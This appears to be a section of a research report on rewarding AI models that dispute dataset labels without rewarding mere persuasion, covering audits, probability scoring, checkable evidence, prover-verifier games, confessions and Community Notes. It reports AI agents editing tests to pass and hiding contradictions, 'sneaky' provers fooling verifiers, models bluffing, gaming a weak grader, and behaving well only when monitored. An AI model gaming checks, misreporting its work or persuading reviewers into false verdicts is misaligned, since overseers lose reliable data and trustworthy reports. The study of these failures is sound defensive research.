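Forensic scientists face a similar problem to reviewers reading a justification. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners in one early experiment changed 17% of their own previous judgements of the same fingerprints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

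One response is linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the procedure: an examiner records the distinctive features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, then compares the two. The procedure limits what the examiner may change after seeing the suspect's print and requires the examiner to record any changes.

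After the FBI's laboratory wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, it put more emphasis on examining the evidence before the suspect's features. *Biased and Biasing* explains that an official investigation had pointed to circular reasoning, in which the suspect's features influence what an examiner sees in the evidence. In a label dispute, a justification could likewise lead a reviewer to see a fault in an answer they would otherwise consider correct.

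Some forensic scientists object that more context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical analysis by Thompson that challenges this claim when the context is irrelevant to the comparison, as with disturbing photographs of victims. Such information can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes an examiner more willing to declare a match.

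Unlike those photographs, a good justification can contain facts that the reviewer needs. *Biased and Biasing* recommends controlling the order of relevant information too, starting with the most objective. For flags, that would favour having the reviewer record an answer before reading the justification over hiding the justification completely. The reviewer could then change the answer only by citing a specific fact that they had missed.

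### People who decide before seeing AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways to make people think before relying on AI, including having them decide before they saw its suggestion. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the most effective ones.

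Experts may hold on to their first answer too firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts immediately, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnoses. The results below are for the findings that experts usually agree about.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
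|---|---|---|
| **AI shown immediately** | 96% | 62% |
| **Own diagnosis first** | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first seems to have protected the radiologists from some bad advice but also kept them from following some good advice, though the groups were too small to establish such modest differences. If the figures are right, showing the AI's verdict immediately is better when the AI is correct more than two-thirds of the time. The radiologists who decided first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and they took about as long as the other group.

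Other experts give advice more weight. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared experts' estimates before and after they saw AI advice. On average, the second estimate was about halfway between the first and the AI's. This shift shows how much the AI influenced the experts but not how much harm it did, since moving towards good advice is sensible.

Physicians in a randomised trial did about equally well whether they made their own diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who made their own diagnosis first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. But the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next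 steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. When physicians diagnosed first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it had not seen a physician's answers. If the reviewer of a flag is a model, developers should withhold the label and justification until it has recorded an answer, because telling it to ignore them may not work.

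## What could be rewarded instead of acceptance?

If developers only change what the reviewer sees, the model is still rewarded for acceptance. They could instead base the reward on something that persuasion can't alter. The most direct way is to audit some decisions with a costly but reliable check against the truth.

### Auditing a share of accepted flags

Suppose developers audit a random share α of the flags that the reviewer accepts. If the audit finds that a flag was wrong, the model loses *P* points instead of gaining *a*. A rejected flag still costs *b*. The expected reward for a wrong flag is then

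$$f\,[(1-\alpha)a - \alpha P] - (1-f)\,b$$

The first term covers the wrong flags that the reviewer accepts, and the second covers those the reviewer rejects. For a perfect persuader, *f* is 100% and the second term disappears. Even then, a wrong flag loses points on average if

$$P > \frac{a(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

If *a* is 1, *P* has to exceed 99 when developers audit 1% of accepted flags, 19 when they audit 5%, and 4 when they audit 20%.

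A penalty of this size makes certain falsehoods unprofitable, but it doesn't remove the reward for persuasion. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, α is 5% and *P* is 19. An accepted wrong flag then earns nothing on average, while a rejected one loses a point. A model that has already sent a doubtful flag is still better off if the reviewer believes it. Winning over the reviewer stops helping a wrong flag only when acceptance costs at least as much as rejection, which requires

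$$P \geq \frac{(1-\alpha)a + b}{\alpha}$$

With these numbers, that is 39, about twice the first threshold.

Higher penalties also deter honest flags. The table uses the earlier invented example of 1,000 disagreements with persuasive justifications, where the model had a 60% chance of being right on 600 labels and a 30% chance on the other 400. It now assumes that 5% of accepted flags are audited. The net gain doesn't count the few wrongful wins that the audits would reverse.

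| Penalty *P* | Model flags if its chance of being right exceeds | Flags sent | Net gain in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No audits** | 0% | 1,000 | 96 |
| **19** | 36% | 600 | 162 |
| **39** | 59% | 600 | 162 |
| **60** | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The two middle penalties stop the model from sending its weaker flags, which did more harm than good. The highest penalty stops it from sending any flags, including the 600 that would have improved the data. Developers therefore can't just choose an enormous penalty to be safe.

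### Audit errors and rare penalties

The derivation assumes that audits are always right. If an auditor recognises only 80% of the wrong flags it examines, auditing 5% of flags is like auditing 4% perfectly, and the first threshold for *P* rises from 19 to 24. Developers can make up for that kind of error with a larger penalty or more audits.

Wrongly condemning a right flag is harder to fix, because a larger penalty makes it worse. Language models may be prone to this error. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether models could use a verified record to judge the honesty of a source of reports. In one situation, Qwen 72B identified every lying source but cleared only 62% of the honest ones. In another, it cleared 42%. Suppose an auditor caught every wrong flag but also condemned 58% of the right ones. In the example with a penalty of 19, the model would need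 a 66% chance of being right before a flag was worth sending, so it would send none.

Rare penalties also make training noisy. Suppose a misleading phrase leads to ten wrongful acceptances in one round of training. With a 5% audit rate, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is audited, in which case training only rewards the phrase. Over many rounds the penalties would discourage it, but developers may not train for that long. Auditing more flags during training, with a smaller penalty for each error, would give the model a steadier signal but would cost more.

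Telling a model that its work will be audited does not replace training it on the audit's results. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, which meant editing the test file or writing code to satisfy the bad test. Half of the main runs included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change. After correction for multiple comparisons, the warning had no significant effect on cheating.

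The bad tests resembled wrong labels, and an honest agent would have reported them. The two Claude models never cheated, but GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65% to 86% of their runs. In their reasoning, those three recognised the contradiction 95% of the time, but they clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. In a later set of 280 runs, adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests eliminated cheating. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused some of the original cheating, since the agents had also read that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

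### Scoring a stated probability

An audit can score the model on a probability rather than a yes-or-no flag. For each disagreement, the model reports *x*, its estimated probability that the label is wrong. If the audit finds that the label is wrong, *y* is 1, and otherwise *y* is 0. The model loses (*x* − *y*)² points. This is the Brier rule, which Guan and Hou also used to train their estimator.

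If the model really believes that the label has a probability *q* of being wrong, its expected loss is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the loss is smallest when *x* equals *q*. If *q* is 30%, reporting 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 90% has an expected loss of 0.57. The justification doesn't appear in the formula. A model also can't do well by always giving the same cautious answer. If 27% of the disputed labels are wrong, always reporting 27% loses about 0.20 per item, while a model that can tell the wrong labels from the right ones loses less.

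With this reward, the model also no longer has to choose between flagging a label and staying silent, as it does in the audit scheme. A model that is 60% sure can report 60%, and the developers can decide whether that justifies an expert's time.

The weakness is in the items that nobody audits. If they earn nothing and the model can't predict which items will be audited, honest reporting is still the best policy. But even a small reward for acceptance on the unaudited items can spoil this. Suppose the reviewer accepts flags with a probability equal to the reported *x*, and each acceptance on an unaudited item earns *k* points. The best report then becomes

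$$x = q + \frac{(1-\alpha)k}{2\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. With 5% audits, a *k* of just 0.01 raises the report by 9.5 percentage points. If *k* is 0.1, it rises by 95 points, so a model that believes a label has a 30% chance of being wrong would report certainty. Developers who adopt probability scoring should therefore stop rewarding acceptance entirely.

A model might also learn to recognise audited items. Auditors can check arithmetic more easily than essay quality, so they may rarely audit essays. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers gave versions of a model different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers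 warn that this good behaviour could disappear if the model realised nobody was monitoring it. Auditing some items of every type would at least prevent a model from telling by type alone whether an item will be audited.

### Paying for evidence that a program can check

Some evidence can be checked without relying on a reviewer's trust. If a model claims that a program fails on the list 5, 5, 3, a computer can run the program on that list. If it claims that a document contains a certain sentence, a computer can search for the sentence. Developers can reward the model only when such a check succeeds and ignore the surrounding argument.

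In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on a task similar to disputing a "correct" grade. Each model saw a short program and could either call it correct or call it buggy and supply an input on which it failed. Calling it correct always earned a fixed reward. Calling it buggy earned a reward only if a checker ran the input and found that the program behaved differently from a reference version. Half of the programs contained a bug, so a model that called every program correct would be wrong half the time but always rewarded.

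Honesty should survive if an attempt to expose a bug earns more on average than the bluff. Let *p* be the chance that the model's proposed input works, and let the payment ratio be the payment for a confirmed bug divided by the payment for "correct". The condition is then

$$p \times \text{payment ratio} > 1$$

For one of the code models, *p* was 73.5% before training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Across programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in widespread bluffing. Some models below it could still recover if training improved their evidence quickly enough.

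A control experiment on the logic puzzles shows why the check has to examine the evidence itself. Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded some models at random, with the same average reward that the checker would have given at the start. Slightly below the threshold, all four models trained with the real checker recovered and ended between 68% and 85% honest, while all four rewarded at random collapsed into bluffing because better evidence did not increase their reward.

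Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite problem. When *p* times the payment ratio was 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Their false bug reports were never rewarded, since no input can expose a bug that isn't there, but training the models to say "buggy" about faulty programs also made them say it about correct ones. When the value was 2, both models judged correct programs about as well as before. In a label dispute, a large reward for proven errors could likewise lead models to report errors that don't exist, even with a perfect checker.

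### A critic that has to name the fault

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar check to train one model against another. A generator writes a biography or a program, and a critic names one fault that the output is likely to contain, such as a false date or an input that the program can't handle. An external validator checks the claim, so this critic doesn't have to persuade a judge, unlike the critic in Google DeepMind's maths debates. The critic earns a point if the fault is real, and the generator earns a point if it isn't.

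The validator for biographies compared the named fact with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact instead reached 86.7% but took 439,000 checks, compared with RLAC's 77,000. Training on scores from a reward model, with no factual checks, reached 72.3%.

The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC raised the stronger of two base models from an average of 55.1 to 56.6 across several benchmarks, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, and the fixed-test method ran about 7.9 million.

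Only around 40% of the tests the critic proposed exposed a real error, and the validator dismissed the rest. Without further training, the critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid the faults the critic usually named. When writing biographies, the generator got around a fixed critic partly by stating fewer facts.

The results depended on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's factual accuracy fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after.

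The main limit of checks in label disputes is that they may confirm a fact without settling the question. Running the second-largest-value program shows that it returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, but whether 5 is wrong depends on the line about repeated values. Bottman and Oblomkov's programming experiment had a reference version that supplied the right output, but a disputed example may not have one. A search can confirm that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the model's conclusion or that the next sentence doesn't contradict it. Developers could require the model to quote both the failing input and the rule it relies on. The reviewer would then only have to judge whether the two conflict.

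### Training the reviewer too

Another approach is to train the reviewer to resist persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier could learn from the new tricks in each round of sneaky solutions.

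People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. In exchange for clarity, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The training also needed the true answer to every problem, so for label disputes it would have to use examples with trusted labels. Developers would then be relying on the reviewer's skill to carry over to disputed examples. They would also need to keep the sneaky prover they had trained out of real reviews.

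Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a single model to handle challenges to its own answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer in 84.1% of cases when it was wrong and the challenger was right, but it kept its right answer in only 53.3% of cases when the challenger was wrong. Gemma-2 9B's figures were 93.2% and 25.1%, so it usually gave way whether or not the challenger was right.

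In one method, the model answers a question, argues against its own answer, rules on that argument and then answers again. A program compares both answers and the ruling with the known solution. The reward penalises giving up a correct answer and refusing a valid correction equally, because penalising only the first would teach the model to keep its answer even when it is wrong. The model gets no reward for making its counter-argument persuasive.

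Against 11 leading models, the trained versions gave up fewer of their correct answers than versions trained in ordinary ways, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Training for accuracy alone improved the models' first answers but hardly changed how often they gave in. This suggests that even a flag reviewer that is good at the task needs practice at judging challenges.

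Neither approach guarantees that a model can explain a correct flag. In DeepMind's experiment with true labels, the critic learned to identify wrong solutions much faster than it learned to lead the judge to the right verdict.

### Rewarding an honest confession

Training could also reward a model for reporting how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut raises that score and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

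In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in nine.

The grader doesn't know the truth either, so the model might be able to persuade it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, but argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a false denial would fool the grader half the time. The model still does better by confessing if the grader recognises an honest confession more than half the time. In the terms used for flags, confessing is better whenever the grader's *t* is higher than its *f*.

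One experiment used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The grader became worse at spotting these failures in the main answers. But the same grader also scored the model's confessions, and it could check a miscounted sentence that the model pointed out even if it couldn't find one alone. In these confessions, the model increasingly admitted missing the word counts, until it did so almost every time.

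In a confession, a model could admit that it ran 20 tests and reported only the one that supported its flag, and a log of its work would confirm this. But a model that has sincerely misread the task does not know it has anything to confess, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion. A flag is also an accusation against someone else's work, and a false accusation may be just as easy to write as a true one. The argument that honesty is easier therefore applies more to a model's reports about its own conduct than to the flag itself.

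Keeping the two rewards separate also means that confessions could help clean the data without removing the incentive to win disputes dishonestly. If a model wins dishonestly and then admits it, developers can restore the original label, but taking back the reward for winning would give the model a reason not to confess next time.

### AI-written notes rated by the public

The largest public system that rewards AI for human approval is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate notes.

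Several of the system's designers had warned about persuasion before this began. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the ratings to train AI writers, but also described a risk of "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. As models improved at research, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. One suggested remedy was to have one AI criticise each note and another defend it before people rated it.

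Community Notes now rewards approval fairly directly. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total, leaving out some notes that few people rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The largest AI writer uses a model trained on what people previously found helpful. The writer also predicts which of its notes will fail and deletes them, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, it produced 52% of the notes shown to the public.

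It does have some safeguards against unsupported claims. For posts with pictures or videos, a separate check compares screenshots of the post with the cited sources. If a note claims that an image is old, for example, the source must contain exactly the same image.

According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Most notes of both kinds never received a verdict. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke.

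These figures measure acceptance, so they can't show whether the difference came from more accurate notes or more appealing ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides limited evidence on this question from a field test. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters scored the AI notes higher and more often praised their sources and neutral language. But when raters were not fully satisfied, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference).

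The AI notes' clearest advantages were in sourcing and tone. They also received fewer unfavourable ratings, so the share of all raters who called them incorrect was probably lower. But a rater who believed a false note wouldn't have marked it as incorrect.

Raters have stopped some obvious mistakes, but a persuasive justification can do damage even when the reviewer doesn't accept it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one AI note that seemed not to account for President Trump's second term and another that called him a private citizen. Neither appeared publicly. A third misdated a video of an October 2025 protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and a US senator repeated the claim.

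Challenging a draft seems to help, at least by the raters' standards. In another version of the system, an AI drafts a note and revises it after people suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that suggestions disputing the draft's main claim improved its ratings-based helpfulness score the most.

None of these studies had experts check a random sample of approved AI notes, so they don't provide a value for *f*. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of a set of notes entirely accurate, but those notes were about COVID-19 and vaccines, and the study came out in 2024, before AI writers joined. Requiring agreement between people with different politics protects against one-sided arguments, but less so against false claims that look plausible to everyone. Zhou's panel of judges had the same weakness.

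### What developers tell their models about persuasion

AI developers also set written rules for how their models should disagree. In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told models to inform people without influencing them or trying to change their minds. In 2025, it replaced this with guidance to seek the truth together with the user. Its models should not agree with people just to please them, or steer people towards the models' own agenda. OpenAI counts hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively as steering.

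In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic allows its Claude models to change people's minds by legitimate means. It asks Claude to rely on evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude should also say when a decision seems mistaken, while respecting the right of the person in charge to make it.

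Under either set of rules, a model could flag a label and argue its case, but it could not omit the line about repeated values just because that line favoured the label. A reward for acceptance encourages such omissions, and the DeepMind critic did not keep to its instructions to be an honest broker under a similar reward. Developers could reinforce these rules by scoring compliance. For example, they could plant cases where they already know the best argument for the label, then deduct points whenever the model's justification leaves it out.
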